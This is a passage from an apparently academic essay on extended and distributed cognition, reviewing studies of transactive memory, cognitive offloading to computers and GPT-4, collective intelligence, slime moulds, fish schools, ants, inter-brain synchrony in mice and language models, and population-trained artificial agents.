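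Destefano and colleagues used this to challenge Kirsh and Maglio's claim that epistemic actions increase with skill. Part of the support for that claim came from two players who had each practised for 20 hours and were probably still in the range where the actions become more common. But the tournament game showed each piece in full from the start, so players had no reason to turn it early to reveal its shape. Destefano and colleagues don't count such turns as epistemic, because they reveal information that players couldn't work out by thinking. Players who scored over 100,000 made trips to the wall with fewer than 2 per cent of pieces, which is consistent with Kirsh and Maglio's 1 per cent.

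The decline among experts fits Wayne Gray's soft constraints hypothesis, which holds that people choose between remembering something and looking it up by comparing the time and effort each takes, with no built-in preference for either. Practice makes mental rotation faster and easier, so a skilled player stops using keypresses as a substitute.

Gray's theory is the closest this research comes to what Adams and Aizawa asked for, a regularity that covers both brains and tools. A defender of extended cognition could say that the mind treats inner and outer sources alike because both are part of it. Rupert could answer that the theory describes how a control process inside the head picks a source, and that a shopper who compares two shops by price does not become part of either. Both views predict the same keystrokes and response times, as they do for most laboratory findings about tools.

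### Couples who remember together

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s to describe couples. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) compares a couple to separate computers, each of which holds its own data and a directory of roughly what the others hold. Someone who can't find the candles in a blackout can ask a partner who knows where they are. One partner's brain stores the location of the candles, and the other's stores whom to ask. The AI agent that tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs lacked transactive memory.

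The directory entry is itself a representation, and it is wrong if the partner has forgotten the information. People form these entries by agreeing on who will handle the bills, by noticing what their partner is good at, and by knowing who heard some news first or most recently. With strangers, they start from stereotypes about age and sex.

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and split up the others, pairing each person with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 facts from seven categories, such as food, history and television. They studied without talking and expected to be tested as a pair. In half of the pairs, the experimenters assigned each person some of the categories to remember. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separately wrote down what they remembered.

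The table gives the average results. The number of facts that both people recalled is calculated from the two columns before it. The chance figure is the overlap expected if all facts were equally easy to remember and the two people's memories were independent. The paper gives two versions of the strangers' averages, and the table uses the ones that agree with the paper's overall totals.

| Pair | Categories assigned | Facts recalled by either | Facts recalled per person | Facts recalled by both | Overlap expected by chance |
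|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | No | 31.4 | 18.9 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Strangers | No | 27.6 | 16.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Couple | Yes | 23.8 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Strangers | Yes | 30.1 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 |

Couples did better than strangers when the experimenters assigned no categories and worse when they did. The couples' advantage without assigned categories is statistically weak and would miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The evidence that assigning categories harmed couples' performance is much clearer. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this harm because they thought a new system would interfere with the one couples already have. Couples agreed on which of them was the expert in 5.5 of the 7 categories, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 by chance.

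If partners had divided the facts between them, the facts each remembered would have overlapped less than chance predicts. In every kind of pair they overlapped slightly more than chance predicts, even among strangers the experimenters had told to divide the work. Some facts are easier for everyone, which raises the overlap and could hide a mild division of labour. Still, the couples' advantage came from each person remembering more, and Wegner and colleagues place the effect in individual memory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a partner's presence changes what a person stores than that couples divide a list between them.

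It is also unclear why the assignments harmed couples. A clash between two systems should reduce recall most where a person has to learn the partner's usual categories. But among the 21 pairs with complete data, couples recalled significantly less than strangers (17 per cent against 28) only for facts in a person's own area that the experimenters had also assigned to that person. Wegner and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction may disrupt something people do smoothly without thinking, as analysing a tennis stroke can spoil it.

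### Groups trained together or apart

In 1995, Liang and colleagues tested transactive memory by training people to assemble a radio and then having them work in groups of three. Some people trained with their future group, while others trained alone and joined a new group. A week later, the groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. From videotapes, Liang and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from members learning who was good at what.

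Training together also makes people more comfortable with each other, so such a comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing who knows what. Replacing a member of a trained group is a more direct test. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) describes a 2007 experiment in which some groups developed such a system and then had one member replaced. These groups tended to keep working as if the old member were still there, and their assembly work suffered. When the experimenters prompted them to pause and think about what the group now knew, they did better than groups whose membership had never changed.

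In this substitution test, the experimenters changed one part of the population and left the other members' directories as they were. The outdated directories led the groups to make the kind of mistake one would expect if members relied on the directories' content. The prompt let members update their directories, much as retraining lets an agent adapt to a missing resource.

Lewis and Herndon warn that many researchers reduce transactive memory to a shared understanding of who knows what. The members must also know different things, and they must have ways of passing new information to the right person and getting it back later. If everyone in a group relied on Maria to know the wiring, and she had forgotten it, they would agree on whom to ask but nobody would know the wiring. Lewis and Herndon also note that the usual questionnaire measures specialisation, trust and coordination, which are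 signs of transactive memory rather than parts of it.

In *Do Interacting Groups Perform Better Than Aggregates of Individuals?*, Charles Pavitt objects to treating such memory as a property of the group, arguing that applying ideas about individual minds to whole groups risks bringing back the discredited notion of a group mind. The directory account doesn't need a group mind, because every item in the directory is in somebody's head. Pavitt could accept the radio experiment and describe the group as three people who know useful things about one another. As with Hutchins's navigation team, the group is still a sensible unit for explaining performance, since replacing one person can make the other two worse at their jobs.

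According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds*, people who recall a list as a group produce fewer items than the same number of people recalling it separately. Group members remind one another of items and correct one another's errors, but these gains don't make up for the loss. A fair test of a group's memory should therefore compare the group with the pooled answers of the same number of individuals, since almost any group looks good compared with one person.

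### Information saved on a computer

Wegner later asked whether people treat a computer as they treat a knowledgeable partner. In one of the four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), students typed trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected them to be erased remembered more. In another experiment, a message named the folder where the computer had saved each statement, and students remembered the folders better than the statements.

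The folder names work like directory entries. The student remembers where the information is and relies on the computer for the rest, just as the partner in the blackout relies on someone else's memory for the candles. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using a physical action or outside resource to reduce the mental work of a task.

The experiment by Sparrow and colleagues that other researchers have failed to replicate tested a different claim, that hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered trivia questions and then named the colour of words shown to them. People name a word's colour more slowly when its meaning is already on their minds, and after hard questions the students were slower with words like "Google". FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment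 in 2018 and found no reliable effect (p = 0.45 with all the data pooled). *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports a Berlin experiment on 117 people that took account of Sparrow's comments on the failed replication and was also inconclusive.

Neither replication tested whether people remember saved information less well. Schooler and Storm tested this in 2021 and found the effect only when people regarded the saving process as reliable. This resembles Clark and Chalmers's condition that Otto automatically trusts his notebook, but Schooler and Storm's finding is about when people stop memorising. In their 2016 review of research on offloading, Risko and Gilbert write that people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and that they can misjudge them.

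None of Sparrow and colleagues' participants searched the internet for the facts they had to remember. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a 2021 experiment in which some people looked up information online and others received the same information to read. The searchers found what they needed, but the readers learned more. The researchers explain this by proposing that people are less likely to store information once they see how to reach it reliably.

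### Students who practise with a language model

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran one of the strongest tests of offloading to a language model. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with only their textbook and notes, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version that used teachers' advice to give hints without giving away the answers. All then sat an exam without any help.

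The ordinary chat interface raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary interface scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

Defenders of extended cognition could say that the exam removed part of the system that had been solving the problems, as if someone had taken Otto's notebook away. That explains why scores fell from their level in practice, but not why the students did worse than classmates who had never had the tool, which means they had learned less during practice. Defenders of embedded cognition can explain both results by saying that a student who gets answers from outside does less of the mental work that leaves a lasting memory.

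Both versions used the same model, so the difference in exam results came from how students used it. In the terms used for artificial agents, the way a person learns to work with a tool is part of the training protocol. An experimenter who studied students only during practice, while they had the model, would have seen high scores in both conditions and missed the difference in what the students could do alone.

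### Mistaking other people's knowledge for one's own

People are often unaware of how much they rely on others. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after attempting the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

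Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, thinks the illusion arises partly because people fail to separate what they know from what others know. In 2016, he and Nathaniel Rabb tested this by describing invented natural phenomena without explaining how they worked. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomena and others that scientists did not. People rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon. Brown University (2016) summarises the result as a sign that we depend on a community of knowledge. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the same pattern in China, which they chose as a more collectivist society than the United States.

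Sloman and Rabb found that scientists' understanding of a phenomenon raised participants' ratings only when participants could in principle get at the scientists' explanation, and not when the work was secret. Access to the knowledge therefore seems to matter. The higher ratings might otherwise just mean that people assume a phenomenon is simple if science has explained it, but secrecy would not make a phenomenon less simple.

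Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Sloman proposed in 2019 that people keep detailed causal knowledge of only a few subjects and, for everything else, a coarse model with markers showing that the details are available elsewhere, in other people's heads or in the physical world. Someone might know that a car's transmission passes power from the engine to the wheels, and that a mechanic knows the rest. The marker is like an entry in a couple's directory, except that it can point to a profession whose members the person has never met.

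These markers let people use a large body of knowledge even though each person holds very little of it. But the markers are inside the individual, so the proposal doesn't require anyone's mind to extend into a mechanic. The experiments on understanding also create a problem for a generous view of extended belief. Participants felt that they understood phenomena that Sloman and Rabb had made up, and for which no explanation existed. If the feeling of access were enough for knowledge to count as one's own, these participants would have understood the made-up phenomena.

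The same confusion may cause social harm. Rabb, Fernbach and Sloman think that people who know least about a subject are the most likely to mistake others' knowledge for their own, and that this may explain why their opinions are often the most polarised. A marker can also point to a person or community that is wrong.

### Collective intelligence as a measured factor

Collective intelligence can mean that a group does something its members couldn't do alone, or that it has a general ability that shows up across many tasks. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested for the general ability in 2010, with 699 people working in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

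Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a general factor, g, a single score that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. Woolley and colleagues applied the same statistics to groups and called the resulting factor c. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) report in *Socially-Minded Intelligence* that c accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance across the tasks. If performance on five tasks were uncorrelated, each factor would account for only about 20 per cent.

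Surprisingly, a group's general ability, c, had little to do with its members' average intelligence or that of its most intelligent member. It correlated instead with the members' average skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, how evenly they took turns speaking, and the proportion of women. If this is right, a group's general ability depends on something that individual intelligence tests do not measure.

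Other researchers disputed both the factor and its independence from individual intelligence. Credé and Howardson argued in 2017 that a general factor explains little of the variation in many group tasks, and that some of the apparent pattern could come from groups that made little effort on any task. In the same year, Bates and Gupta reported three studies in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the proportion of women.

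Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded in 2021 with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, c, which predicted performance on tasks outside the set used to measure it. How a group worked together predicted c better than its members' skill did, though skill mattered more than the 2010 study had suggested. The proportion of women also predicted c, and the members' average skill at reading emotions helped to explain why. This is much stronger evidence for c than the original study provided, but several of the researchers had worked on c from the start.

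Bingley and colleagues instead criticize c for not measuring what a group does for its members. Their example is a researcher who wants to write highly cited papers as first author. A cohesive laboratory that shares authorship evenly might score well as a group but help this researcher less than a fragmented one would. They propose measuring how well people switch between acting alone and acting as group members, and how much a person's own abilities grow when working with others.

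Researchers have also mostly observed how groups work together rather than controlling it. Groups whose members take turns evenly may do better because of the turn-taking, or they may take turns because several members have something useful to say. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by imposing equal speaking time on randomly chosen groups and checking whether they do better on new tasks.

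## Animal groups and recordings from interacting brains

People bring years of memories to an experiment, so it is hard to establish what information each of them stores in their own head. Some animals are simple enough for researchers to work out what an individual can sense and store, and therefore what must come from a trail or the group. In mammals, researchers can record from two or more brains at once and look for activity that rises and falls together.

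### Slime moulds and their trails

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no nervous system, and it can spread across a laboratory dish. Parts of the cell pulse faster near food and slower near salt or light, and the pulsing drives the cell's contents towards the food. As it crawls, the cell leaves a mat of transparent, nonliving slime.

Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, tested whether the slime that a slime mould leaves behind works as a memory. They put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the jelly beneath the barrier, so a cell that followed it crawled into the U and had to back out to reach the well. Roboticists use the same trap to test robots that steer by their immediate surroundings.

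On clean jelly, 23 of 24 cells reached the sugar within 120 hours. Reid and colleagues put another 24 cells on jelly that other slime moulds had crawled over for two days, so that slime lay everywhere and hid each cell's own trail. Only 8 of these reached the sugar, and on average they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered as the cells on clean jelly. The coating did not slow the cells down. It did not hide the sugar either, because without a barrier the cells found it about equally fast on both surfaces.

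Covering the dish with slime is a substitution test on the environment, and it shows only that the cells depend on telling their own trail from clean ground. A simpler experiment with a Y-shaped path gives better evidence that the trail is a representation. Reid and colleagues coated one arm with slime from the same laboratory stock, and 39 of 40 cells took the clean arm. The cells had never been in the coated arm, so the slime misled them, as a false notebook entry would mislead Otto. When both arms had slime, the cells went into either, so they could cross it.

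It is less clear what the slime stands for. It could mean "I have been here" or "a slime mould has been here". For a cell alone on a clean dish, the two meanings coincide because the only slime it touches is its own (which also makes the slime an artifact in the formal sense that Martin and colleagues defined). They differ on the Y-shaped path, where cells reacted to slime that others had left. If cells react this way in the wild, the trail is partly the population's record, and it would save a cell from searching ground that a neighbour has already searched.

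Slime moulds also store some information inside their bodies. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, describes work by Kramar and Alim on the network of tubes that makes up the cell's body. Tubes close to food thicken while tubes further away shrink, and the thickened tubes record where the food was. Reid and colleagues suggest that chemical traces left in the environment were an evolutionary step towards internal memory. Their experiment makes this plausible by showing that an organism without a brain can use such traces, but it cannot show which kind of memory came first, because it studied a living species that has both.

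### Fish that find the dark together

Golden shiners are small freshwater fish that swim in schools and prefer shade. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, studied how the fish find shade. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013), the researchers put between 1 and 256 fish in a tank and projected a moving pattern of light onto it, dark in the centre and bright towards the edges. They added small dark patches that drifted at random, and used software to track each fish.

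Groups of fish followed the dark area as it moved, and followed it much better once the school covered a large enough area. Single fish swam faster in bright water and slower in dark water, but they did not reliably turn towards the dark. They responded to the brightness where they were, and a fish cannot determine from that alone which direction is darker.

A school can find the direction of darker water because its members stay together. When one side of the school reaches darker water, the fish there slow down, and the rest turn with them. Suppose fish swim abreast in a row 50 centimetres wide, at 10 centimetres per second at the bright end and 8 at the dark end. If the row holds together, it turns towards the dark by (10 − 8) / 50 = 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees, every second. Slowing down also packs the fish more closely, and a dense group attracts other shiners.

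This differs from the usual explanation of why groups do well, which is that averaging the members' rough estimates cancels the errors. Berdahl and colleagues mention such pooling as a frequent benefit of group living, and Princeton University cites a 1907 study in which 787 people's guesses together came very close to the weight of an ox. Those people each had some idea of what an ox weighs, but a shiner has no estimate of where the dark lies, so there is nothing to average. The University of Bristol, where one of the researchers later worked, adds that a fish in a large school is unlikely to know the school's size, so the improvement with size does not require any fish to change its behaviour.

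Size probably helps because of the drifting patches. In a perfectly smooth gradient, a row twice as wide would have twice the difference in speed between its ends, so it would turn at the same rate as a narrow one. But a small school can fit inside a stray patch or lie along its edge, and turn the wrong way, while a large school spreads over several patches whose effects partly cancel. National Geographic's *The real wisdom of the crowds* reports that the ability collapsed when schools fell below a certain size. Iain Couzin, the senior researcher, warns that overhunting might therefore cause a migratory species to lose its way quite suddenly, though this extrapolates from one species in a tank.

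The school is the best case so far of information that is relevant to behaviour and is found in a group but not in any of its members. The direction of the dark corresponds to the pattern of speeds across the school, the school turns because of that pattern, and a stray patch can make it turn the wrong way. Whether the pattern is a representation depends on whether it has the function of indicating the direction. Shiners might slow down in the dark for some other reason, such as hiding, and follow the shade as a by-product. Berdahl and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and they claim only that the group senses the gradient.

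The school senses the light gradient but has no memory of it. Marstaller and colleagues' measure R, the information that internal states add to what the sensors provide, would be about zero for the school as a whole, because its members' light readings together already contain the gradient and their speeds depend only on the light.

### Ants and people with the same load

Groups are usually hard to compare with their members because the two face different problems in nature. Moving a large load to a target is an exception, since both ants and people do it alone and in groups. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave both species the same puzzle at different scales. Each had to maneuver a T-shaped load through a maze with narrow gaps.

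Ants did better in larger groups. Nautilus' *The collective power of ants* quotes Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, as saying that ants "do not try to grasp the geometry of the maze" and understand only that they must carry a load together. But a large group tended to keep the load moving in the same direction, which helped it avoid repeating failed attempts. Dreyer and colleagues treat this persistence as the group's short-term memory.

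How well a load keeps its direction depends on how the ants pull. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* reports that in this kind of ant, carriers take hold all around the load, line up their forces and take turns. Because the carriers follow one another's pull, the load can keep moving the same way after the ant that started it in that direction lets go. An ant that arrives with fresh information can still redirect the load, because the group amplifies its influence.

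Persistence alone is weak evidence of memory, since a rolling ball also keeps its direction. A stronger test would be to hold the load still for a few seconds and then release it. If the ants resumed the old direction, something would have stored it. Replacing all the carriers during the pause would then show whether the ants or something else, such as a scent on the floor, held the information.

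One person solved the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants, because a person can work out the shape of the problem, but people, unlike ants, gained little from working in groups. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a group whose members could communicate did about as well as its average member. When Dreyer and colleagues restricted communication, groups of people did worse. Ants have no plans to reconcile, whereas each person in a group may have a different plan, which the others can't use until that person conveys it. The load experiment therefore supports the idea that simple individuals can gain more from a group than clever ones, though a puzzle that one person can manage leaves little room for a group of people to do better.

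### Activity that two mice share

Researchers record from a mouse's brain because they cannot work out what it stores from a few rules of movement. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) put miniature microscopes on pairs of mice and recorded the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex while the mice interacted freely. This region, at the front of the brain, helps regulate social behaviour. The researchers recorded glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons and are the majority of neurons in the cortex, in 13 pairs (9,006 cells). They recorded GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other neurons, in another 14 pairs (3,331 cells).

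To find the activity that two mice had in common, Zhang, Phi and colleagues used a method called partial least squares correlation. Let X be a table of one mouse's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for its partner. The method chooses a list of weights u for the first mouse's neurons and a list v for the second's, each of length one, so that the covariance

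cov(Xu, Yv)

is as large as possible. It then looks for further pairs of lists at right angles to the earlier ones. The researchers kept the pairs whose correlation was higher than in time-shuffled data, and called them shared dimensions. The activity left over in each mouse was unique to it.

For example, suppose some neurons in one mouse fire when it chases the other, and some neurons in the other mouse fire when it flees. Both sets get large weights because they are active at the same moments. Neurons that fire only when a mouse grooms itself get small weights.

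About 30 per cent of the variation in the inhibitory neurons' activity was shared between the mice, compared with about 5 per cent in the excitatory neurons. This is probably largely because 45 per cent of the inhibitory neurons responded to social behaviour, against 10 per cent of the excitatory ones. When a divider separated the mice, neither type had any significant shared dimensions. Mice that spent more time interacting with each other shared more activity, particularly when they fought.

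The weights also make it possible to tell that the shared activity reflected both the mouse's own behaviour and its partner's, including partner behaviour unrelated to what the mouse itself was doing. The unique activity reflected mainly the mouse's own behaviour. So each mouse seems to have neurons that represent its partner's behaviour, while the partner has neurons that represent its own. The activity of these two sets of neurons is bound to correlate because both represent the same behaviour.

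### Removing the shared part

Nobody can yet switch off a particular combination of neurons in a living mouse without affecting the rest, so Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained two artificial agents, each with its own recurrent network of 256 units, to move around a grid. The explorer earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and the chaser earned them mainly for bumping into the explorer. The agents developed shared dimensions as the chaser learned to chase. Agents that earned rewards only for exploring developed almost none, even when they could see as much as the others.

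The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity just before the network chose each move. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect on the chaser's behaviour.

The chaser's shared dimensions carry information about where the explorer is and what it is doing, so a chaser without them should be bad at chasing whether or not the explorer's matching activity matters. The experiment shows that the chaser uses its own representation of its partner. Testing whether the match itself matters would require breaking the correlation while preserving that information. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes the result as direct evidence that synchronized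 neural patterns "causally drive social interactions". That claim is stronger than the intervention supports, and the intervention was made in only one artificial agent and not in mice.

UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes a different intervention by the same laboratory, in pairs of mice that had to act within 0.75 seconds of each other to get a reward. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, another region at the front of the brain, made them cooperate much less. This shows that cooperation depends on the region, but the region does many things besides matching a partner's activity.

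*Social context modulates multibrain broadband dynamics and functional brain-to-brain coupling* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that used light to stimulate the prefrontal cortex of both animals in a pair. Pairs interacted more when the stimulation was synchronized, but not when it was out of sync. This is the most direct evidence that synchrony contributes to social behaviour. Even so, synchrony may work by making both animals ready to interact at the same moments.

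*Shaping inter-brain plasticity* tested whether pairs of human strangers could learn to raise the synchrony between their brains by watching a live measure of it. The researchers expected a gradual rise, but the pairs who got real feedback improved significantly only in the last of three sessions. A pair might raise the measure by doing the same thing at the same time, so the feedback does not separate synchrony from shared behaviour.

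### Other reasons for brains to correlate

Two brains can synchronize without influencing each other. If two strangers in different cities watch the same film at the same time, their brains respond to the same explosion at the same moment. Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* mentions this as one straightforward explanation of synchrony. Similar behaviour has the same effect. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that different animals that behave in similar ways have similar patterns of neural activity over time. The brain activity of any two animals that run, fight or fall asleep together should therefore correlate to some extent.

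A common control is to pair each animal's recording with one from the wrong partner. *Meso-Py*, which imaged the surface of two mice's brains at once, found an average correlation between the brains of 0.19 while the mice were together and about zero before and after. Pairing recordings from different trials gave 0.02. The increase was absent in mice whose brain fluorescence did not depend on neural activity, so it was not caused by movement of the equipment or by the light. The wrong-partner control removes the effect of whatever is the same in every trial, such as the moment when the mice come together, but not the effect of anything both members of a true pair did or felt at a particular moment.

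Researchers can deal with more of the problem by measuring behaviour and subtracting its effect. Lee and colleagues recorded four mice together for hours and found that their brain activity was correlated. Their movements were correlated too, because the mice huddled and dozed together for most of the session. After the researchers subtracted the correlation expected from movement, more remained among grouped mice than among mice recorded in separate boxes. However, they sorted movement into only three states (moving about, moving the head, and still), so finer similarities in movement could account for some of the remaining correlation.

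Zhang, Phi and colleagues measured behaviour in far more detail, using 75 features such as speed, posture and head direction. Coordinated movements accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in what the mice did, and for only a fraction of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. This is good evidence that the shared activity does not come only from the two animals making the same movements. But all the features together explained only about 28 per cent of the shared activity, so most of it could have other causes, such as sounds, smells or a common state of arousal.

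Influence between brains can be modelled too. *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions* proposes a model for bats in which each animal's activity affects the other's. In a simplified version for two animals with activity a and b,

da/dt = −sa + cb and db/dt = −sb + ca,

where s is how fast each animal's activity dies away by itself and c is the strength of the influence between them. Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the average of a and b dies away at the rate s − c and the difference at the rate s + c. If the influence is positive, what the bats have in common should therefore be larger and slower than their differences. Recordings from a group of four bats agreed with this. A slow input that reached all of them, such as a change in the light, would also make their average larger and slower, so the pattern fits influence between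 brains without proving it. In the model, c stands for everything that one bat does and the other perceives, and there is no direct link between their neurons.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The dispute about behaviour resurfaced in 2026 in the journal PNAS. Yang and colleagues had recorded brain waves from pairs of people who memorised material together or independently, and described the pairs with a "quantum-inspired" model. They used the mathematics of quantum theory but did not claim that the brains were physically entangled. Antonia Hamilton and Ivana Konvalinka replied in a letter titled "Behavioural similarity likely drives interbrain neural synchrony". They pointed out that certain brain rhythms weaken after an event or an action. If two people respond at similar times, their rhythms weaken at similar times, and measured synchrony will rise.

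Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Hamilton and Konvalinka*, agree that shared sights, movements and tasks contribute to synchrony and that wrong-partner and behaviour-matched controls are essential for interpreting it. But they say their model measures the relation between two brains rather than the similarity of their activity. In support, they report that cooperating and working independently produced different states although participants saw the same things, and that an exercise intended to increase empathy also changed the states although the memory task was the same.

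The reply does not remove the worry. One of the measures in the model is the phase-locking value, which is high when the gap between two rhythms stays constant. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the positions of the two rhythms in their cycles, it is

PLV = | average over time of exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂)) |.

The measure equals 1 when the gap between two people's rhythms never changes and is near 0 when the gap varies at random. A picture that resets both people's rhythms would keep the gap steady for a while even if neither person influenced the other, so a measure of relation is open to the same objection as a measure of similarity. The two experiments hold the sights and the task constant, but people who cooperate or feel more empathy may also time their actions differently or pay attention at the same moments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues leave combining their model with wrong-partner and behaviour-matched controls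 to future studies. Until someone does this, the behavioural explanation remains the simpler one.

### Two language models in conversation

Researchers have also looked for synchrony between language models, where they can record every internal state. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a sofa. They used six small models from the Mistral and Llama families, released in 2023 and 2024, and tested all 21 pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. At each turn, they recorded the model's internal state after it had read all its input and just before it began to write.

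They then fitted a linear formula that predicts one model's state from its partner's preceding one, and tested it on conversations it had not seen. Its accuracy, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if the formula does no better than guessing the average. For a model A with L layers, the synchrony score in one direction is

Sync(A→B) = (1/L) Σ max(0, best R² over the layers of B),

where the sum runs over the layers of A. The final score averages the two directions. It came to 0.46, 0.55 and 0.75 for three pairs that the researchers examined closely.

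In one control, a model only read the conversation, with no instructions to reply, and its states predicted its partner's less well. In another, the researchers tried to predict states one or more turns further ahead, and the score fell sharply. They conclude that synchrony depends on real engagement and on timing.

Shared text can explain more of this than the controls suggest. Each model's prompt includes the whole conversation so far, so at neighbouring turns the two models have read nearly the same words. Shared text would also explain why the score falls at longer gaps, because the later prompt contains remarks that had not been made at the earlier turn. The passive reader shows that reading the same words is not enough for a high score, but it also lacks the instructions to speak. A model about to answer in character is likely to be in a different internal state from one that is not,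 whoever its partner is.

A more basic reason to doubt that the score measures anything passing between the models is that a model's state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt and the model's fixed weights. Someone could save the transcripts, feed them to each model separately a year later, and get the same states and the same score without any conversation. The score therefore measures how well two models' states after processing overlapping text, along with their roles and instructions, can be translated into each other. This is informative about the models, but it would be strange to call it a live connection.

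Pairs with higher scores also did better in the role-play, as rated by another language model. To check whether general ability could explain this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues controlled for the models' scores on tests of following instructions and reasoning over long texts.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation of synchrony with social performance | After controlling for following instructions | After controlling for long-text reasoning |
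|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral with Llama | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama with Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The researchers say the relation remains positive and significant, but a correlation of 0.27 among six pairs is far from significant. For the Llama models, then, the link could come largely from newer models being better at following instructions. The researchers leave open whether synchrony causes better performance and call the term "neural synchrony" metaphorical.

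In a further, more telling experiment, they had each model name its current emotion before it spoke, and hid that word from its partner. The partner's internal states still predicted the hidden emotion better than chance. The partner could have inferred the emotion from what the model went on to say, as people do. Like the mice, each model seems to hold a representation of the other, built from what it can observe.

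### Correlated states and shared representations

Some theorists draw much larger conclusions from synchrony. *Synchronized Minds* uses it to support a theory of collective mind, in which brain rhythms extend beyond the individual brain. Viktor Müller (2026), in *Self-organization and circular causation as synergetic foundations of social interaction*, holds that interacting people form a higher-order system that constrains its own members. His examples include choirs. In recordings of eleven singers and a conductor, breathing and heart rhythms aligned only sporadically at rest but strongly during singing, even when the singers closed their eyes. The conductor's breathing tended to change first.

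Müller is right that a choir's tempo constrains each singer, and that no singer sets it alone. But the singers can hear one another, and they breathe at the same points because they are singing the same piece. Each can keep the tempo in their own head and correct it by ear. This mutual influence is real but compatible with embedded cognition.

Correlation is the wrong sign to look for when asking whether one representation is spread over two brains, because high synchrony is more like both brains holding the same information. Suppose two people need a four-digit code to open a safe. If both know all four digits, their memories match perfectly, but each has a separate representation of the code and could open the safe alone. If one knows only the first two digits and the other only the last two, their memories may have nothing in common, yet it makes sense to say that the code is spread over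 both people, because they can open the safe only together.

Information that neither brain contains alone, but that the pair uses and can be misled by, would show that a representation is spread over two brains. The school of shiners comes closest to this. Its members need not have matching states, since the school turns because fish in different places swim at different speeds. The mouse recordings suggest instead that each animal represents its partner. An experimenter could look for a representation spread over both brains by checking whether the two together predict the pair's next move better than the more informative brain does, and then disturbing the relation between them. Private conventions, such as those that artificial agents develop when they learn together, may be a better place to look than synchrony, because the meaning of a signal then depends on how both partners use it.

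## Artificial agents that learn in populations

Two agents that learn a task together may settle on private signals that no other agent can read. Researchers can test for this through cross-play, a substitution test that replaces each agent's partner with a stranger. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of its own policy, which is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Its self-play score is what it earns with the partners it trained with, and its cross-play score is what it earns with partners from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination is success with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without further training.

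### The lever game

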